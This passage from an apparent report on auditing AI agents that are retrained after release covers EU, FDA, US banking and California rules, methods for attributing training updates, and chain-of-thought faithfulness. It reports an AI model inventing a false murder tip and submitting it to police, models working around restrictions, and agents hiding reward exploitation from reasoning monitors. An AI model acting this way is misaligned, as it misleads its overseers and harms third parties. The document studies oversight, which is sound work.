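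But requiring perfect results would reject good versions. An agent with a 0.1% error rate in each of these situations would make about 36 errors across all the replays. The retailer should set acceptable limits before the test and look for incidents that have become noticeably worse.

The retailer can search for new kinds of error by giving both versions the same recorded conversations and comparing what they do at each payment decision. If they disagree in 0.5% of 100,000 conversations, staff need to examine only 500. Those 500 should include any payment error the new version makes where the old version was right. The retailer would have to reduce randomness in the agent's choices first, or compare the probabilities of each choice, because two runs of the same version can also disagree. This comparison misses situations that arise only when the new version says something different and the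 customer responds.

Releasing the update gradually can catch larger faults. A new version that fails in 1% of conversations has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its first 300, which is about two hours of the retailer's traffic. Checking payments promptly could then stop the release before it caused $20 million of losses in a month. It would take 60,000 conversations to have the same chance of detecting an error that occurs once in 20,000, so payment limits and the ability to restore the old version have to stay in place long after the release.

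The retailer could also pool the results of successive versions, as Waymo does. If errors fell from 120 in one year to 60 in the next on the same amount of traffic, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But with monthly updates, the second year's total would cover 12 versions, and the latest would account for only about five of the errors.

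## What laws and auditors ask about a system that changes after release

Even if wrong payments have clearly fallen, an auditor reviewing a $20,000 loss may still ask why the agent paid that account, what the retailer changed afterwards, and what shows that the change worked. To explain the payment, the retailer needs the conversation, the tool results and the business rules that applied at the time. To show what it changed, it needs copies of the weights and the harness from before and after. To show that the change worked, it needs test results or live counts for both versions.

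Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. The retailer can prove that it added a payment block on a certain date without knowing why the model chose the wrong account. Errors can also fall after an update for unrelated reasons.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Most of the requirements in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either products or safety components covered by EU product law, such as some medical devices, or systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment and law enforcement. Customer refunds are not listed, so the high-risk requirements probably would not apply to the refund agent, but it would still have to tell customers that it is a machine.

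The same retailer might also use AI to rank job applicants, a use that is on the list. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), builds its main example around such a retailer. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A retailer that builds and uses its own hiring agent has both sets of duties.

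### What already applies and what the EU postponed

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026.

| Duty for high-risk systems | Article | Formal start |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging | 12 | December 2, 2027 |
| Information for deployers | 13 | December 2, 2027 |
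| Control of feedback loops | 15(4) | December 2, 2027 |
| Monitoring and log-keeping by deployers | 26 | December 2, 2027 |
| New assessment after a substantial modification | 43(4) | August 2, 2026 |
| Monitoring after release | 72 | August 2, 2026 |
| Reports of serious incidents | 73 | August 2, 2026 |
| Explanation of individual decisions | 86 | August 2, 2026 |

The 2027 dates apply to Annex III systems, such as hiring tools. The postponed duties for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

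Articles 43(4), 72, 73 and 86 therefore apply on paper already, but they probably have little practical force yet. They concern high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those the EU postponed. The Omnibus also exempts systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly from that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.)

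An agent that keeps training could lose this exemption. A hiring tool that the retailer releases in 2026 and leaves alone could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. If the retailer significantly changes the design in 2028, the full rules apply, including the conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The Act's recitals treat a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", so the uncertainty about which updates count as substantial also applies to the exemption.

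### Records, instructions and feedback loops

Article 12 of the *EU AI Act* requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Providers of other systems decide for themselves whether to record the prompt version, the stored rules the agent retrieved or the probabilities of its actions. An operator that expects to replay incidents should record all of these. Six months of logs would also be too short a period for rare failures, since the refund agent would make only about 60 serious errors in that time.

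Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous, any changes planned in advance, and how to collect and interpret the logs. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe features of the system that help explain its output. This is the closest the Act's technical requirements come to requiring an explanation of how a model reaches a decision, and the phrase "where applicable" leaves much open to interpretation.

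Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any loops that remain. For example, a hiring agent trained on the later performance of people it recommended would never learn that it had wrongly rejected someone. The refund agent has a similar problem when training counts an unnoticed overpayment as a success.

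### When an update becomes a new system

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

In CERRE's example, the retailer starts to use its hiring system for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. These changes are likely to be substantial. It is harder to judge a lower cut-off for the shortlist, a supplier's switch to a newer underlying model, or routine retraining on the last 12 months of applications, which might slightly shift accuracy between demographic groups.

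The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and the original assessment and technical documentation cover it. A provider could describe the reward, the sources of training data, the tests and the acceptable range of performance, and then train within those limits.

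It is less clear whether this would cover training on a newly discovered failure. The retailer can plan a procedure for handling incidents, but it can't foresee what the agent will learn from each one. If regulators accept a fixed procedure with performance limits, training on incidents could continue without a new assessment each time. If they expect the provider to predict how the agent's behaviour will change, many corrections would fall outside the exception. The Commission's guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation when CERRE published its analysis in June 2026.

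Changes to the harness are not automatically exempt. CERRE proposes that the guidelines cover revised system prompts, new tools, different filters and weaker human oversight as well as fine-tuning. A new prompt can change an agent's behaviour as much as new weights do. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, and such companies have an interest in predictable rules, but the proposed list of changes follows naturally from the Act's definition.

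A narrow change to the code may still be easier to assess. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests for aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. The retailer could plausibly argue that a block on payments to unknown accounts doesn't affect how the agent answers delivery questions. The retailer would need test results to argue the same about a weight update.

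Judging each system separately can miss risks that arise when one system uses another's output. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates patients' surgical risk, and others use the estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them. The retailer would face the same problem if it retrained a fraud detector whose scores the refund agent uses.

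#### The FDA's version of a planned change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application to market a medical device. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. The agency finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

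The guidance recommends a plan with three parts. The description of modifications lists what may change, including whether updates happen automatically and whether they differ between hospitals. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria and release the update. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

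For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a scan-reading program for a new type of scanner, as long as the program still detects a stated share of tumours. A promise to keep improving the program would be too vague. If the new version fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan.

Acceptance criteria are hard to write when failures are rare, because checking them takes large tests. But the plan at least requires the manufacturer to choose the test before seeing the result, so the manufacturer can't pick whichever measure happened to improve.

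### What operators must report

Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, set out in *Article 73*. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and within these limits after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

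| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---:|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider may submit an incomplete first report, but must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Reports normally go to the national authority. With some exceptions, they now go to the EU's AI Office if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

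Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. This is particularly relevant to frequent training, because an operator with a five-hour training cycle like Cursor's could produce 72 new versions within the 15-day limit. The operator can still protect customers quickly by blocking payments or restoring an older version, but it should first save an exact copy of the weights, harness and data involved in the incident.

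The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for these incidents, and invited comments until November 2025.

California's reporting law is much narrower. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a retailer that only uses such a model does not have to report anything. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

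Four kinds of event count:

- access to model weights, or their modification or theft, without permission, resulting in death or injury
- loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

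The incident report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to identify the cause or prove that a correction worked, but it must publish a new transparency report before releasing a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

### US banks and the gap for agents

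For 15 years, a document called SR 11-7 set out US bank supervisors' expectations about models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

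A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that ran the refund agent would therefore have to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. KPMG (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for information on these systems, so more specific guidance may follow.

The excluded agents could still benefit from the same methods. The guidance describes three parts of validation: checking whether a model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as conditions change. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get the model changed. A bank might have to validate a supplier's model without seeing its code or training data.

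Simple rule-based software does not count as a model under the guidance, so a program that compares two account numbers would not be covered. The guidance also excludes agentic systems, including the agent that proposes the payment. The bank would have no specific supervisory guidance on model risk for either, although the agent is far harder to check.

### Which rules ask which question

| Rule | Why the action happened | What changed | Whether the change worked |
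|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Investigation of the incident | Corrective action | No specific test |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation to the person affected | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Articles 43 and 72 | Not the main purpose | Assessment of substantial changes | Continued compliance |
| FDA change control plan | Not covered | Description in advance | Tests set in advance |
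| US bank guidance (excludes agents) | Understanding of the model's limits | Records of changes | Comparison with real outcomes |
| California's SB 53 | Short description of the incident | Report on a substantially modified model | No specific test |

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer makes using the output of most Annex III systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A rejected job applicant could learn, for example, that the system ranked applicants, that a missing qualification lowered their score, and that a recruiter accepted the ranking without an interview.

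Article 86 does not expressly require the retailer to trace that score through the model's weights, and no other rule in the table expressly requires such tracing. The US bank guidance mentions interpretability measures, which are meant to show what drives a model's output, but only as one option alongside comparison with other models. The FDA's plans depend mostly on performance tests.

In an investigation, the EU's AI Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system the office supervises and to explain that system. European authorities can also obtain source code in limited circumstances. But the EU AI Act doesn't specify what a good explanation of a training update would contain. An auditor with a contractual right to ask for explanations could set a stricter standard than any of these laws.

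### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A case from 2026 shows how much a company can account for without explaining the model's internals. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The police found that the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators.

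Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic published its report two days later.

The report gives a fairly clear immediate cause. The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The harness was at least partly at fault, though the missing rule doesn't explain why the model invented a sighting.

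UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, which summarizes Ars Technica's reporting, gives a different account. In it, the model had instructions to stop before the final submission but sometimes went past that point because it expected another confirmation page. This account may mix up two incidents. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a separate case in which Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping beforehand. Anthropic's own words, quoted by The Pulse of NH, are better evidence for the Philadelphia case.

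Anthropic attributed most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The term usefully describes a pattern but doesn't explain what in the model's training produced it. It also fits the Philadelphia case poorly, since no instruction there prohibited the form.

According to UA.News, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped the automated test and added a further check. It also halted, moved offline or redesigned other tests, and cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards were reliable. The Los Angeles Times adds that the company was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely.

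To show that the corrections worked, Anthropic repeated the tests and reported that new tools had blocked all the unwanted actions. This is a reasonable check on known incidents, much like replaying the refund agent's wrong payments with a new block in place, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of mistake. It also doesn't show whether the training changed the model, because a tool can block an action that the model still tries to take. An auditor could ask Anthropic to repeat the tests offline with the tools switched off and compare how often the old and new versions try to submit a form.

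Neither the EU's reporting deadlines nor California's would have prevented most of the delay. The incident caused no injury and happened outside the EU, so neither reporting rule appears to apply. Even if one had, its 15-day limit would have started when Anthropic learned of the tip, and the company told the police nine days later. The other 72 days passed before anyone noticed. Monitoring duties such as those in Article 72 address late discovery more directly, but they set no deadline for discovering a failure.

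## Explaining what reward-based training changed

An auditor who wants to know what a training update taught the agent could start with the arithmetic of the update. Suppose the retailer trains its refund agent on replayed incidents, using 100 updates of 512 rollouts each. If every rollout is 500 tokens long, each update is roughly

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{512 \times 500}\sum_{i=1}^{512}\hat{A}_i\sum_{t=1}^{500}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

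The retailer can log every term in this sum, and an auditor with the same weights and software could in principle recompute it. But each rollout's single advantage applies to all 500 of its tokens, and adding up 512 rollouts mixes corrections to the account check with changes in tone, length and anything else that varied. Each update also changes the rollouts used for later updates. After training, the retailer has a log of about 26 million scored tokens and a new set of weights, but no description of what the agent learned.

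### Explaining decisions and copying the policy

Many older methods for explaining reinforcement learning date from 2018 and 2019, when researchers mostly studied agents far smaller than today's language models. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that drove a single action, such as pixels on a game screen. For the refund agent, it might highlight the account number in the customer's message. This would show an auditor where to look, but not why the agent gave that number more weight than the one in the order record.

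The VIPER method copies the whole policy into a decision tree that people can read, but the copy is only approximate. A tree that made the same decision as the refund agent in 99.9% of conversations would still differ in 100 conversations a month, ten times the number of serious errors. The tree could therefore leave out the fault and still match the agent that closely.

Reward decomposition predicts the value of an action separately for each part of the reward. For a refund with a 1% risk of a serious error, paying saves about $5 in staff time but has an expected loss of about $200. If the agent predicted a loss of only $2, an auditor could see that it had underestimated the risk. But GRPO doesn't train a model to predict future rewards, so the retailer would have to add one, and that model's predictions might not match what drives the agent's choices.

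In some experiments, explanations have helped people find faults in agents. Rachum and colleagues cite one in which an agent playing Space Invaders could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they looked at altered game scenes that showed what would have changed the agent's action. Rachum and colleagues also cite a less encouraging test, ALMANACS, in which no explanation method helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than it could without an explanation.

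### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

Rachum and colleagues propose EvalXRL, a benchmark based on the idea that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks. They have published the design and three hypotheses but no results yet.

The researchers would deliberately break an agent and give it to a "coder", a language model such as Claude Opus 4.8 with basic programming tools. The coder gets the source code, the broken agent's parameters and one explanation method. It can use the method repeatedly, test its ideas, retrain the agent and submit a repair. A separate system that the coder can't alter then runs the repaired agent and calculates

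$$\text{repair score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *P* is the agent's performance on its task. If the broken agent scores 40, an agent without the fault scores 100 and the repaired one scores 85, the repair score is 0.75.

A capable coder might fix the agent without any explanation, so each method's main result is its repair score minus the score of a coder given no method. Another coder receives a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty is in repairing it rather than diagnosing it. The researchers plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method.

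The candidate environments are a small treasure hunt, a data centre's cooling system and a network of traffic lights. In the treasure hunt, one fault makes the agent give too little weight to future rewards, so it settles for small treasures nearby. In the data centre, one fault is a sensor that reads 5°C too high. Another, which does not appear in the code, is that an agent trained in summer weather may have to work in winter. The candidate methods include saliency maps, decision trees, reward decomposition and counterfactual analysis, which compares what the agent did with alternatives.

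Rachum and colleagues expect different methods to help with different faults, and they expect that a coder who knows the fault will sometimes fail to repair it fully. Their boldest prediction is that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, because it accurately reports a symptom rather than the cause. That would be a useful warning for auditors, who may assume that an accurate explanation is harmless.

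Requiring a coder who uses the method to outperform an equally capable coder who doesn't is a strong test. But a language model may read explanations differently from a person, and it may recognize textbook faults from its training data. The score also depends on how well the researchers write the instructions for each method. For the refund agent, the test would have to use replayed incidents, because the fault hardly affects its average performance in ordinary traffic. A good repair score also would not answer an auditor's questions. Rachum and colleagues accept that a method might raise the score without building real understanding, and that accountability is a separate purpose.

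Language models can also write the explanations, as the inspectors in CARE do. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues asked three models to explain 91 failures in two simple games, one of which involves landing a spacecraft. The explanations were coherent and often correct. The researchers then removed the spacecraft game's name and reversed the order of the data. GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became more concise and, if anything, more helpful according to the automated judge, but less correct, which suggests they had relied partly on prior knowledge of the game. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure. GPT-5 was also the judge, with one researcher checking its scores, so small differences mean little. But an investigator's fluent account of a wrong payment needs to be checked against the records.

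### Tracing an update to its rollouts

Instead of explaining the new behaviour, the retailer could ask which rollouts taught it. The direct test is to leave some rollouts out, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears. Cheaper methods estimate the answer from gradients. One of the best known, TracIn, gives a training example *z* the score

$$\text{Score}(z) = \sum_{\tau}\eta_\tau\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_\tau)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(b,\theta_\tau)$$

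where *b* is an example of the behaviour in question, *L* is the loss, τ runs over saved versions of the weights and η is the learning rate. The score is positive if learning from *z* moves the weights in a direction that also makes *b* more likely.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested several attribution methods on a behaviour with a known cause. In a short round of supervised fine-tuning, a model with 1.5 billion weights began to associate the prompt "frobnitz" with the nonsense word "QZXBT". The model was then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, some rollouts earned a bonus for containing "QZXBT". A good attribution method should identify the rollouts that earned the bonus.

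The gradient methods picked out these rollouts more than four times as well as chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size alone, ignoring the behaviour, worked about as well and beat every targeted method in two of three training runs. Groups with equal rewards contribute no gradient, and the bonus made rewards differ, so a large gradient showed that the model had learned something in that step but not what. Within the early steps where learning took place, no method did meaningfully better than chance. For the refund agent, large gradients would likewise point to groups that contain a failure, which the retailer can already find in its reward log.

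Results for individual rollouts were unstable. After correction for response fluency, one targeted method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the second model, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly better than chance. Two auditors could therefore apply the same method to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

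Retraining gave a much clearer answer. In earlier, closely matched runs, leaving out the bonus rollouts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other rollouts made no difference. This is good evidence of cause, but retraining is expensive. To test the effect of one incident, the retailer would need to train one version on all its incidents, one without the incident in question, and one without a randomly chosen incident. Training each version three times would take nine runs, or about $230,000 of rollouts at the earlier price of $25,600 per run. Repeats are needed because the planted behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts across three runs with identical settings.

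Attribution scores can be useful for training even if they are too unreliable for an audit. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) used them to discard rollouts that pushed the model away from a set of good worked answers. Compared with ordinary PPO, this raised exact-match accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and dataset in the main results. A filter can improve average accuracy even if it wrongly keeps or discards many rollouts, but an auditor investigating a particular loss needs the score for that incident to be right.

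Nautiyal did find one encouraging result for single tokens. In all three runs, the gradient of the planted word matched that of the same word in real responses. This suggests scoring only the tokens where the refund agent chooses an account, rather than the whole conversation. The experiment covered a single made-up word, so it doesn't show that the method works for a judgement spread over several steps.

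### Comparing the model before and after training

Researchers use model diffing to find differences between the old and new models. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into features. Researchers try to interpret each feature from the texts that activate it. Ideally, the retailer would find a new feature that activates when an account doesn't match the order.

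A feature that seems new after training may simply reflect the data used for the comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a way to separate the effects of training from those of the data. Researchers adapt the autoencoder first to the old model on the new data, then to the new model on the old data, and finally to the new model on the new data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably came from training. The survey also raises doubts about how faithfully such features represent the model.

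Reward-based training may not have added a new feature to the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic leaves recognizable signs inside a model, but it also cites research showing that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing abilities. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly proposes that reasoning models may learn when to use mechanisms they already had. The refund agent can presumably compare two account numbers already, so training may only make it do so more often.

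The same paper has a good test for such explanations. It reconstructs the difference between two models from parts that people can interpret, then measures how much of the trained model's performance the reconstruction recovers. An auditor could use the shortfall to judge how much of the change an explanation leaves out.

Simpler comparisons may do nearly as well. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model describing how two models behave performed about as well as an autoencoder method. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores two models give to possible next tokens, and could separate two topics when fine-tuning had covered both. It criticizes earlier methods for costing too much or struggling with complicated training. Both approaches look for systematic differences, so the retailer would have to run them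 on replayed incidents rather than ordinary conversations.

#### What the changed weights reveal

Reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, but an update is still hard to inspect. Even if only 5% of the weights change in a model with 7 billion, that is 350 million weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* also found that the changed weights are spread over nearly all of the model's weight matrices, so they do not form a compact part that someone could examine separately. Training only those weights produced a nearly identical model, which shows that changing them is enough to produce the improvement.

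Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that BF16, a common low-precision number format, cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. An update of 0.000003, the size of a typical learning rate, therefore shows up only in weights smaller than about 0.0008. The gradients themselves affect nearly all weights, and training at higher precision reportedly removes the sparsity.

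*The Path Not Taken* (2025) replies that rounding makes a real pattern more visible but does not create it. In its experiments, reinforcement learning tended to avoid changing the weights most important to the model's existing structure. The two accounts are partly compatible, since rounding can hide small changes while training still changes some weights more than others.

An auditor cannot learn from either account what the changed weights mean. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared two models trained by reinforcement learning and found that their updates to the same layer pointed in almost unrelated directions. If that holds generally, an auditor could not look for a known "account-checking" pattern in the weights, because another successful training run might produce a different one.

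### Whether written reasoning gives the real cause

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The refund agent might write "the account matches the order, so I will pay", which looks like the explanation an auditor wants.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a model's chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what caused the answer. Each step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning should include every critical cause. The logic should also be sound, but this requirement is less strict because a model can honestly describe a bad argument.

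Models often fail these tests. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. When the suggestion influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorized table of approximate sums, but its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one. Some researchers argue that tests with planted hints overstate the problem, and these models are now old. Still, the results show that written reasoning is not sufficient evidence by itself.

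The problem may be worse for agents, because much of what influences them arrives through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 open-weight models, when given information about a user's preferences, such as political views, recorded in their reasoning a decision to tailor the answer to them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they read a summary.

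Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. The study concerns preferences, so the gap may be a different size for payments. But the refund agent reads order records and emails through tools, and its reasoning might omit an influence such as an account number in an email signature.

#### Rewarding an agent for reasoning that matters

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried to train an agent that decides well and gives reasons an auditor can inspect. The agent follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time. The refund agent's choice between paying a customer and referring them to staff is similar, because holding back can also be correct.

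The researchers used Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. They trained it with GRPO under two rewards. One counted only correct decisions. The other added a bonus of 30% if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

where *d* is 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not. The table includes a version fine-tuned to decide directly. Macro-F1 gives speaking and silence equal weight, although silence is much more common.

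| Version | Written reasoning | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should not | Silent when it should speak |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | Yes | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| GRPO for accuracy | Yes | 0.520 | 32.9% | 39.5% |
| GRPO with the reasoning bonus | Yes | 0.549 | 25.4% | 47.4% |
| Direct decisions | No | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |

GRPO gave no clear improvement, because the differences between 0.536, 0.520 and 0.549 are within the variation between repeated runs. GRPO made the agent more willing to speak but no better at judging when to speak. The most accurate version gave no reasons.

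A shortage of informative groups, those whose rollouts receive different rewards, does not seem to explain the failure. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the rollouts received the same reward, often because the model was confidently wrong every time. Mendi and Bent cut the share of these silent groups to about three in 16 by using larger groups, more random sampling and longer training, but performance levelled off at the same point. This means the retailer can get informative groups by replaying incidents, but can't be sure the agent will learn from them.

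The bonus also did not make the agent depend more on the content of its reasoning. Cutting the text short disrupted the model's usual format and made it act more as it would without reasoning, so the agent could earn the bonus regardless of the text's content. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more decisions. After a correction for this disruption, the content of the reasoning had a modest but real influence.

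Other evidence also suggests that the reasoning affected the decision. Before the model began to reason, its internal activity predicted the decision only slightly better than the conversation alone did (0.66 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance). By the end of the reasoning, the score for internal activity was 0.98. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of reasoning to the difficulty of the task, and tests that role by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether the model follows them. The retailer could run the same test on a replayed incident. If the agent still pays after someone changes "the account matches" to "the account does not match" in its reasoning, its stated reason did not control the payment.

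#### Whether training makes reasoning less reliable

An agent's reasoning can help catch errors even if it doesn't fully explain the agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a monitor, usually another model, can predict something about an agent's behaviour from its reasoning. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only the actions and final answers. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce this benefit, although the company says much larger runs might.

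The risk is greater when training rewards the reasoning itself. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that penalizing bad intentions in the reasoning helped at first, but with too much of this training, agents kept exploiting their rewards and stopped revealing it. If the retailer penalized the words "I have not checked the account", the agent might still skip the check but no longer mention it.

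Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't remove every danger. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a badly specified reward can also make reasoning less informative. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training for shorter reasoning usually reduced faithfulness, mainly because the final answers became less consistent, but left most of the reasoning's value to a monitor intact.

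Some of the damage may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that strengthens the statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, this stage restored most or all of the monitor's lost performance. The retailer should therefore measure its agent's reasoning before and after each update, as it does the failure rate. It could also ask the agent a follow-up question after a suspicious payment. OpenAI found that follow-up questions made monitoring more effective, especially when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply.

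### When the training charts look normal

The charts that developers usually watch can also fail to show a problem. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) describes training runs in which the loss, the reward and the mean divergence from the reference model stayed stable while the most extreme updates kept growing in one place, the text agents produced after tool calls.

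A tool's output can put an agent in a situation that the reference model would seldom reach, where it gives the chosen action a very low probability. The noise in the update depends on the square of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{g}) \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose the two models agree except on one sampled token in 1,000, which the new model makes 20 times as likely. The average log-ratio rises by only 0.003, too little to notice on a chart. But the average squared ratio rises from 1 to about 1.4, so a few tokens have a large effect on the update.

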